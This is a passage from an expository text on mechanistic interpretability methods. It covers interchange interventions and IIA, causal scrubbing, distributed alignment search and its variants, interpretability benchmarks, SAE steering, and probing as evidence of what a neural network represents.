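The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The obvious alignment assigns H1 to the first input and H2 to the second. This alignment fails when we run the network on the base (0, 1) and replace H1 with its value on the source (1, 1). Both inputs should now count as true, so the network should answer "true", but H1 + H2 is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it answers "false".

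This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of H1 that fails, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. A cell with no effect would score 75% here, because most answers are "false" before and after a swap. A test of ten random pairs would miss the failure about half the time. The failure is evidence only against this alignment, because rotating the two activations by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that equal the two inputs and pass every swap.

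IIA is an average, so it doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated on one kind of input. *Causal Abstraction* treats it as one of several possible metrics. A researcher could instead report the worst disagreement over all swaps, or compare output probabilities rather than final answers. For a safety question about certain inputs, the worst case on those inputs may matter more than the average over all inputs.

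A swap is much less likely to produce the predicted answer by chance when there are many possible answers. In the Stanford AI Lab's example, a network adds three numbers, perhaps by first adding the first two. The base input (1, 3, 5) gives the answer 9. In the source input (4, 5, 6), the first two numbers also sum to 9. If a cell stores this sum, copying its value from the source run into the base run should change the answer to 9 + 5 = 14. Swapping a cell that has no effect would leave the answer at 9, and swapping an unrelated cell would rarely produce exactly 14.

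In practice, scores can be close to chance even when the network solves its task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks on the equality task, with random vectors as the objects, until the networks answered every test question correctly. They then searched through groups of neighbouring neurons for the best alignment. In the first layer, the best groups scored 60% for a high-level model with both B1 and B2, 64% for one with only B1, and 50% for one that stored the identity of the first object. Searching over directions instead gave much higher scores for the two equality models, so the low scores for groups of neurons were not good evidence that the networks hardly used the equality variables.

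### How the choice of pairs inflates the score

In the extreme case where the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. *Causal Abstraction* points out that IIA then equals ordinary accuracy. Any cell in an accurate network would therefore pass the test.

Random base-source pairs can have a milder form of this problem. If there are ten kinds of object and we choose every object at random, the two objects B1 compares match 10% of the time. B1 then has the same value on the base and the source in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so a cell with no effect would score 82%. To avoid this, the researcher can choose base-source pairs so that the answer should change in half of them, or report separate scores for pairs where it should change and pairs where it should not.

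If the test leaves out certain inputs, the wrong cell can get a perfect score. Suppose no input has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Then H2 is always 0, H1 is 1 exactly when the first pair differs, and H1 alone has an IIA of 100%. "Different" and "first larger" have the same value on every remaining input, so swapping activations between those inputs cannot tell the two variables apart.

Searching also inflates the score, because the best of many candidates will do well partly by luck. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A researcher who has searched for a cell should therefore score it on new pairs and compare it with the best cell the same search finds in an untrained network.

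### False claims that pass every swap

Even an IIA of 100% on all possible pairs does not show exactly what the cell represents. Suppose we replace B1 in the high-level model with a variable that has three values, "equal", "first larger" and "second larger", and the answer depends only on whether the value is "equal". The new model predicts the same answer as the original model after every swap, so {H1, H2} scores 100% again. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two interpretations, although the outgoing weights support the one with two values.

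A clearly false reading can also pass. Suppose somebody claims that {H1, H2} stores the pair (x1, x2) and that the later layers check whether x1 = x2. All the predicted answers are again correct. But the consistency condition rules this claim out, because the cell has the same state on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no value map fits. IIA does not detect this because it compares only the final answers.

Similarly, a cell can have a high IIA even if some of its units are unnecessary. If {H1, H2} also included a unit that affects nothing, all the swaps would still work. We can find such units by removing them from the cell one at a time and repeating the test.

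### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a different test that starts with swaps that should make no difference. If {H1, H2} carries B1 and nothing else that matters, the network should perform just as well when we replace the state of {H1, H2} with its state from any other input that has the same value of B1.

The researcher states a hypothesis as two graphs, one of the network's computation and one of the proposed explanation, and specifies which parts of the two correspond. She does not have to specify how activations translate into the variables' values. The algorithm picks a reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part of the network that matters under the hypothesis, it takes the activations from a random input that gives the corresponding variable the same value as the reference input does. For the other parts, it uses any random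 input. It repeats this at every level of the explanation, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

With the reference (1, 0, 0, 0), B1 is "different" and B2 is "same". The algorithm might take H1 and H2 from (0, 1, 1, 1), where the first pair also differs, and H3 and H4 from (1, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair is also equal. Then d1 is still 1 and d2 is still 0, so the network still outputs "no". Under the alternative hypothesis that H1 alone carries B1, the algorithm treats H2 as unimportant and gives it a random value. Averaged over all references, accuracy then falls from 100% to 69%.

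Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros or averages, which were common in earlier work. The rest of the network might depend on a part's activations only to stay in their usual range. Setting them to zero would then damage performance even if they carried no information about the answer. Replacing them with activations from a random input keeps them in that range and removes only their connection with the current input.

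The researchers applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They measured how much of its performance survived, on a scale from 0% (its loss when the correct labels are shuffled) to 100% (its normal loss). A hypothesis that specified which three attention heads pass information to the output, and gave details about how two of them work, recovered 88%. Adding details about the third lowered this to 72%. To test the full hypothesis, the algorithm combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

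They also tested an explanation of *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts B after the next A. A simple version, in which the model only compares the current token with earlier ones, recovered 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. A more complicated version, which among other things let the model compare three tokens in a row, recovered 86%.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that these results had led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another commenter reported that an existing explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic did quite well on the same kind of test. The method may therefore be a reasonable way to judge incomplete explanations, but no one has established what percentage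 is good enough.

### What each test can miss

Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to sort inputs into classes and never compares the model's answer with the network's. Suppose a hypothesis assigns the correct cells to B1 and B2 but is wrong that the network answers "yes" only if both pairs are equal. All the permitted replacements preserve B1 and B2, so the network does as well as before and the hypothesis passes. Swaps scored by IIA expose the error when neither pair is equal, because the network then answers "yes" and the model answers "no".

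| Claim about the equality network | IIA | Accuracy after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| The correct hypothesis | 100% | 100% |
| H1 alone carries B1 | 69% | 69% |
| The answer is "yes" only if both pairs are equal | 75% | 100% |
| {H1, H2} stores the pair (x1, x2) | 100% | 100% |

Neither test detects the last error. Causal scrubbing misses it because a more detailed variable divides the inputs into smaller classes and so allows fewer replacements. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that a cell stores the entire input allows no replacements, so it passes automatically. Neither test can distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, so a researcher can mistake a detector for one property for a detector for the other.

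Averaging causes a problem specific to causal scrubbing, because changes that raise performance can cancel out errors that lower it. When GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John, some attention heads make the right name less likely. These heads may be useful on other text, but they only do harm on sentences like this one. If a hypothesis ignores them, the algorithm can replace their activations with random ones, which improves the model's score and can hide an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis. Redwood Research describes a similar effect with noise. If two noisy terms each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has variance 3. Taking the terms from separate inputs lowers the variance to 2, so the model may do better because the hypothesis missed a connection. This problem affects IIA less, because IIA checks each swap against a definite prediction.

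IIA can miss a false claim if the researcher doesn't run the right swaps. For example, a cell might carry a useful value b and an irrelevant number n. One later unit computes b + n, another computes n, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Suppose a researcher claims that the first unit carries b and the second is unimportant. If she swaps only the earlier cell, both units change together, n cancels, and every answer is as predicted. Causal scrubbing takes the two units' activations from different inputs, so n no longer cancels and performance drops. Swapping the first unit alone would also expose the mistake, but the definition of IIA doesn't require that swap.

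Causal scrubbing chooses its replacements automatically, but only from inputs in the dataset. If a hypothesis concerns texts with a certain first name at three exact positions, the dataset may contain only one such text, so the algorithm has nothing to replace it with. It also requires the variable to have exactly the same value in both inputs, which rules out most swaps for a continuous variable such as the size of a difference. Redwood Research has experimented with a version that allows approximate matches, but leaves open how to combine hypotheses in that version.

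## Learning where a variable is stored

An interchange intervention tests a cell, but the researcher has to propose one first. Trying every group of neurons is feasible only in tiny networks. A layer of 16 neurons contains 12,870 groups of eight, and a layer of 768 neurons contains more than 10^210 groups of 256. Even a complete search would fail if the network stored the variable along directions that involve many neurons. Researchers therefore search for the cell with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error.

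### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a subspace of one layer that has the effects of a given variable when researchers swap it. The researcher supplies the trained network and a high-level model. She also chooses the layer and k, the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS then repeats five steps with many pairs of inputs:

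1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations on both.
2. Rotate both activation vectors with a matrix R.
3. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute an output from it.
5. Compare this output with the answer the high-level model gives after the matching swap, and adjust R slightly to reduce the difference.

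The search adjusts only R, while the network's parameters and the high-level model stay fixed. DAS minimises the cross-entropy, an error that falls smoothly as the network gives more probability to the answer the high-level model predicts. IIA can't guide the search because a tiny change to R usually leaves the number of matching answers unchanged.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

h* = h_b + AᵀA(h_s − h_b)

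Here h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and A contains the k rows of R that produce the swapped coordinates. The product A(h_s − h_b) is the difference between source and base along those k directions, and Aᵀ converts it back into a change in the neurons' activations. The part of the activations orthogonal to the k directions keeps its value from the base.

The small network that decides whether two inputs are both true shows why this helps. Replacing H1 alone failed on the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) because the first input also affects H2. Swapping the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) changes both units. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source, so their components along this direction are 0 and 1. The swap therefore adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base's activations, which gives (0.60, 1.28). H1 +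 H2 is now 1.88, which is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network answers "true" as predicted.

For a high-level model with several variables, DAS gives each one its own block of rotated coordinates, at right angles to the others.

DAS finds a cell but not a value map, so a researcher who wants to know which activations mean "same" still has to inspect them. The individual coordinates of the subspace need not mean anything either, because rotating them among themselves doesn't change AᵀA and therefore doesn't change any swap. The result also depends on which pairs of inputs are used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes DAS as testing a hypothesis under a specified family of interventions, so a good score supports the hypothesis only for swaps of that kind.

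### Results on the hierarchical equality task

DAS searched for subspaces in the same layers of the trained equality networks where groups of neighbouring neurons had scored poorly. The figures below are IIAs for the first layer, and the DAS rows come from a network with 16 neurons per layer.

| Cell for each variable | B1 and B2 | B1 only | Identity of the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88% | 85% | 51% |
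| DAS, 2 dimensions | 97% | 85% | 50% |
| DAS, 8 dimensions | 100% | 90% | 52% |
| Best group of neighbouring neurons | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| Neurons closest to the DAS subspaces | 73% | 60% | 46% |

When we round the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons (last row), much of the accuracy disappears, so the hand search did badly at least partly because it was limited to whole neurons. In a network with 32 neurons per layer, DAS scored 93% to 99% for B1 and B2. In the second and third layers, even DAS scored only 49% to 67%. The networks had probably combined the two comparisons into an answer by those layers, but the experiment did not test this.

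These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three runs and come from the same pairs that DAS trained on. But DAS could not make the layer fit just any variable, since the same search in the same layer scored about 50%, which is chance level, for the identity of the first object.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for B1 held the result of a comparison or the two objects separately, for a later layer to compare. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace to find a part that carried the first object's identity. The best part scored 50–51%. The network therefore seems to discard the objects' identities and keep whether they match.

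The same check gave a different result in BERT, an early language model, after training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car, and a negation in both sentences reverses the relation. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. DAS assigned each variable 256 dimensions in layer 9 and reached an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation isolated the identity of the first word inside the entailment subspace with an IIA of 98%. The researchers concluded that the subspace stores the two words rather than the relation between them, which the IIA of 100% had not revealed.

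### Comparing rival sets of variables

DAS can also compare several hypotheses about the same task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One natural method is to convert both lengths to metres and compare the results. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately:

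number difference = log 110 − log 1.2

unit difference = log 0.01 − log 1

The first length is larger if the two differences add up to more than zero. Here they add up to about −0.04 (using base-10 logarithms), so the second length, 1.2 m, is larger. Both methods always give the correct answer, so only an intervention can distinguish between them.

Suppose one source question compares 3 km with 5 km, and another compares 2 cm with 9 cm. If we take the number difference from the first question and the unit difference from the second, the first number is smaller and the units are equal, so the network should choose the second length in the base question. If we instead take the first converted length from the first question and the second converted length from the second question, we compare 3 km with 9 cm, so the network should choose the first length.

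In Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, the two difference variables had the highest IIA at every layer that Sasaki and colleagues report. They gave every hypothesis the same total of 1,024 dimensions, and the hypotheses ranked in the same order with 256, 512 and 2,048. The rival variables also scored above the 50% chance level, so the test favours the difference variables but does not show that the others are entirely wrong.

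The model's mistakes also suggest that its own variables may have only a few values, even though the high-level model in the DAS test treats them as continuous. When two lengths were nearly equal, the true difference between them explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences. Two cruder facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

### Learning the size and location of a cell

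With DAS, the researcher must choose the layer, the token and k. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that finding k requires a manual search. Because k is a whole number, gradient descent cannot adjust it directly. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), replaces the sharp cut-off between swapped and unswapped coordinates with a soft one, which training can move gradually. Researchers used the method to find that Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, solves a simple numerical problem in an understandable way. The alignments between variables and activations still held when the researchers changed the inputs and the instructions.

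A simpler approach keeps the existing units and learns a *mask* that selects which of them to swap. The mask has one switch per unit, and training sets the switches so that the swaps have the predicted effects. The units can be neurons, SAE features or principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found that masks over neurons were a strong baseline and that masks over SAE features or principal components generally did no better.

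In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network that picks the token positions where a concept appears and constructs the subspace for it. When they published the method, it had the best results for Llama3-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity at a time. They designed it to reduce the risk that such a powerful search might insert new information into the model instead of finding what was already there.

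### Matching variables to sites by their effects

DAS must train a new rotation for every layer and token a researcher considers. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down the candidates without gradient descent. It swaps each variable of the high-level model between many pairs of inputs and records how the answer changes. It then does the same for each candidate site in the network, which may be a neuron, a group of directions or the activations of a whole layer. The record for one variable or site is its *effect signature*.

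For example, swapping B1 might change the answer in the first and third of four pairs, while swapping B2 might change it only in the second. If swapping the activations at some site changes the answer in the first and third pairs, that site is a good candidate for where B1 is stored, even if nobody can interpret its activations.

PLOT matches signatures with *optimal transport*, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty. It distributes a fixed amount of weight for each variable over the sites, and the penalty for assigning weight to a site is larger the less the site's signature resembles the variable's. PLOT matches all the variables at once and can divide one variable's weight among several sites. In a version for large searches, irrelevant sites may receive almost no weight.

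The weights w then define a swap:

h* = h_b + λ Σⱼ wⱼ(source − base at site j)

In the hand-built equality network, H1 and H2 each reproduce part of the effect of B1, so each might receive a weight of one half. With λ = 2, the formula swaps both units completely, which is the correct intervention. Chang and colleagues use a second set of pairs to choose λ and the number of sites, and a third to measure the IIA. They can also select layers or tokens first and then search for smaller parts within them.

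In tests of PLOT on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, swaps built from principal components, without any learned rotation, came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS's accuracy. Running DAS only at the locations PLOT selected gave about the same accuracy as full DAS in a twentieth of the time. On a small network that adds four-bit binary numbers, this combination was 3.6 times as fast as full DAS.

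### A list of answers instead of an algorithm

All of these methods require a complete high-level model, although IIA uses only that model's answer after a swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces the high-level model with two simpler parts, a list of the answers that correspond to the variable's values and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

Suppose a base question asks for the colour of coconuts and offers four options labelled X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. The variable is the position of the correct answer, and the list is the four labels in order. A source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its correct answer is in fourth place. After the swap, the network should answer the base question with the label in the source's position, which is A instead of C.

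The method computes its training target from the network's own output probabilities. Suppose the network gives probability 0.70 to C, the label in position two, and 0.05 to each of the other three labels. The four labels total 0.85, so position two's share is 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. The method then searches for a subspace that transfers this distribution over positions from the source to the base. It therefore doesn't need the correct answers, even for questions the network gets wrong.

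When a network answers a multiple-choice question wrongly, the position of the correct option and the position of the option it chooses are different variables, so training a subspace on correct answers partly targets the wrong variable. Muratore and Mathis measured how much this matters on school science questions, about 80% of which Gemma-2-2B answers correctly. In swaps where the network had answered the source question wrongly, the base run adopted the network's wrong choice from the source 86% of the time with their subspace, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

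Another experiment changed the option labels without retraining the subspace. When both questions had lowercase labels, every swap moved the answer to the source's position. This happened in 92–96% of swaps when only the source had digit labels, but in 45–49% when only the base did, although the network answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace therefore holds the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the network doesn't use this subspace alone when it answers with digits. DAS subspaces behaved the same way.

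Replacing the carefully chosen pairs of inputs with random pairings of the same sources and bases lowered IIA by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Drawing from a less varied set of sources lowered it by almost six points, so the variety of the sources seems to matter more than the pairing.

A list of answers isn't always easier to write than an algorithm. To study whether a network carries a one when it adds two numbers, a researcher has to list the sum with the carry and the sum without it, which requires knowing how to add them. The list also doesn't guarantee that the subspace is unique. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that another subspace might pass the same swaps.

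### Comparing the methods on shared tasks

To compare these methods fairly, researchers need tasks with agreed variables and input pairs. *RAVEL* (2024) provides one such task, in which a method must change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. If we transfer the country from Tokyo to Paris, the network should output Japan as Paris's country but still output Europe as its continent. No real city is in both Japan and Europe, so a method passes only if it separates two attributes that normally go together. In tests with Llama2-7B, the best method was a version of DAS that was also trained to isolate the attribute.

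The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes the part of RAVEL about the continents, countries and languages of cities. Half of the questions in this part ask about the attribute that the swap is meant to change, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

Another task in the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, with one variable for the position of the answer and another for its label. In the coconut example, swapping the position should produce A, the base's fourth label, while swapping the label should produce D, the source's answer. A third task is adding two-digit numbers. With the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, taking the carry from the source should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source's ones digits add up to less than ten.

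*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a competition on this benchmark. One team entered the variable track with two extensions of DAS. Both extensions pass the rotated coordinates through a nonlinear function during training, and one of them also adds a small neural network. The following table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

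| Method | City's continent | City's country | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | – | – | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| DAS with nonlinear function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
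| DAS with small network | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 81 (94) | – |
| Programmable Semantic Interventions | – | – | 80 (91) | 52 (64) |

DAS beats the older alternatives on all four variables, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns new directions for the variable. Masks over SAE features do worse than masks over neurons, so an SAE seems to offer no advantage for a variable that a researcher can already name. This doesn't count against using SAEs to discover variables that nobody has proposed.

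Scores averaged over layers also depend on which layers contain the variable. If a network computes the answer's position only in its middle layers, even a perfect method will score badly in the others. The best layer's score avoids this problem but slightly overstates how well the method works, because it is the highest of many scores.

Small differences between the methods' scores mean little. Muratore and Mathis repeated one measurement three times and found a spread of about 0.9 points, and a single test pair changes the score by 0.8 points. Their method scores higher than DAS in several parts of the benchmark, but it was also trained on more data and for longer. With equal data and training, the two methods scored about the same. DAS did better on RAVEL, where the network spreads its probability over many answers.

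The extensions of DAS raised the average score for countries on RAVEL from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear search can be flexible enough to learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. They call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as evidence of better explanations.

Every method had trouble with the carry. The baseline methods scored at chance on Gemma-2 and only somewhat above chance on Llama-3.1. One reason for the gap may be that Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma reads it digit by digit. *MIB* suggests that scores may be low overall because the models store the carry in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, or because they do not compute a carry at all. The second explanation would fit Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum by its positions on several circles. The benchmark's variables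 come from a reasonable algorithm for the task, but nobody knows whether the network uses that algorithm, so a low score can be the correct result.

### Whether separate features stay independent

Swapping B1 should leave B2 unchanged. DAS ensures this within one layer by assigning them to orthogonal subspaces, but later layers could still mix their effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can be changed separately.

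They generated sentences with four labelled properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by recorded activations alone, the features separated the properties well. Most features predicted only one property, and simple classifiers could read all four from the features. The main flaw was that each property was split across several features, so a classifier typically needed about ten features to predict a property as well as possible.

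The researchers next *steered* the models, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs. For each value, such as "science", they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest normal activation. A classifier on the final layer measured how far this moved the model towards or away from every value of every property. They summarised the results as

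selectivity = effect on the intended value / sum of the effects on all values of the other properties

A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between paired inputs | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These averages are for training data in which the properties were almost uncorrelated, so correlations in the data are unlikely to explain the side effects. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of the other properties, so each is on average roughly half the size of the intended effect. Some features did much better than average.

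Mueller and colleagues tested whether features interact by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Even when effects add up this way, steering one feature can also change a variable it wasn't meant to change. Suppose a science feature raises the evidence for "science" by 2 and for "positive" by 1, while a sentiment feature raises the evidence for "positive" by 3. Steering both raises "positive" by 4, so the features don't interact, but the science feature still changes the sentiment.

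The experiment probably makes ordinary swaps look worse than they are, because it uses five times the highest normal activation, whereas a swap uses activations that the network produces itself. Earlier work cited by the researchers also suggests that the feature that best detects a property in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Even so, two variables are not necessarily independent just because their cells are at right angles or their effects add up. To test independence, a researcher has to change one variable and measure the network's answers to questions about the other, as RAVEL does. Mueller and colleagues suggest that future methods should train for this independence directly, and that they could build on causal abstraction to do so.

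## When a group of units counts as a representation

If swapping a cell's activations always changes the network's answer as the high-level model predicts, the cell behaves like a variable of that model. Researchers often also say that the network *represents* a property, for example that {H1, H2} represents whether the first two objects are the same. This claim about what the activations mean can be false even when every swap has the predicted effect.

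In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three widely accepted conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and works out how to test each on a language model.

| Criterion | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The cell's activations carry information about the property | A classifier can predict the property from them |
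| Use | The network uses this information in its task | Removing or changing the information changes the output |
| Misrepresentation | The cell can be wrong about the property | Correcting a wrong value inside the network improves the output |

She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. A cell can meet them to varying degrees, and how much is enough depends on what we want to explain.

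*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives a rival definition with two conditions, neither of which mentions error. Part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Taken literally, the first condition allows {H1, H2} to represent "different" but not "same", even though the cell carries perfect information about sameness by being inactive when the objects match. Harding's first criterion avoids this problem because inactivity can carry information too.

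### What a probe can establish

A *probe* is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from recorded activations and then tests on new inputs. Harding connects its success to mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, h is the cell's activations and H is entropy. The last term is the uncertainty about the property that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected cross-entropy error can't be lower than this uncertainty, so a small error sets a lower bound on how much information the cell carries about the property. In the equality network, whether x1 equals x2 has one bit of entropy, and a probe that checks whether H1 and H2 are both silent leaves no uncertainty. A failed probe is much weaker evidence, since another probe might succeed.

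This criterion is easy to satisfy. The activations usually preserve most of what is in the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute the property on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how serious this problem was for ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned the random categories, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its category. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random categories.

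| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe has the highest accuracy, but it can also memorise almost 93% of the random labels. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe relied on structure in the activations or on something else. Selectivity also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is easier to identify which word is present from the first layer.

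*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes the task unlike any real task in language.

### Why information does not imply use

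Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and later layers may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the activations just before the model predicts words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

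| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 94% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

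A probe identified the starts of phrases from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 59%, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was erased. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did, so BERT does seem to use it. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure lowered word-prediction accuracy.

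The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because the erasure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too.

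The null result for phrases also has limits. It comes from an experiment in which the input included the words BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as BERT's training does, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. And as Harding points out, the method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property.

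*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that predicts from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. It broke the probe down into SAE features and ranked them by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs while the text stayed coherent. Switching off an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and a random set flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly disrupted the probe's own predictions. Using the probe's direction to find the features that drive the model's answers would therefore pick out many of the wrong ones.

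Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little about the variable from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors for the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at these positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. Perhaps the middle-layer vectors carry an ingredient of the count, such as the presence of an object at one place. If so, the swaps show that these vectors affect the answer, but not that they represent the count. To represent it, they would have to carry information about the count itself, and the model would have to use that information.

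### Changing one property and leaving the rest

An intervention supports a claim about use only if it changes the right information. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". A researcher who thinks that BERT uses the number of each noun might erase that information and find that the difference disappears, as she predicted. But she may also have damaged the information about which noun is the subject, which would explain the result just as well.

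Researchers can check whether an intervention left other properties intact by training probes for those properties and testing whether their predictions stay roughly the same, though they have to choose which properties to check. Harding also uses probes to decide whether the intervention removed the intended information, because nobody can directly observe how later layers read a property from a cell. If several plausible probes all become less certain about the noun's number, later layers probably can no longer read it either. Harding requires this of every probe that is both accurate and a plausible model of the later computation, but acknowledges that researchers can only approximate the requirement by training a number of such probes.

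Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem if the base and the source differ in only one property. Such pairs are easy to construct for the equality task but hard to find in ordinary text. A swap also copies errors from the source run, so if the network has the wrong value for the source, the base run receives that value even though the high-level model uses the correct one.

### Meaning from causes and effects

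The first two criteria may leave several candidates for a cell's content, because many properties can correlate with its activations. On the *functionalist* view, an intermediate cell gets its content from what produces its activations and what later layers do with them. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a natural account of what {H3, H4} represents, provided that the inputs and outputs already have meanings.

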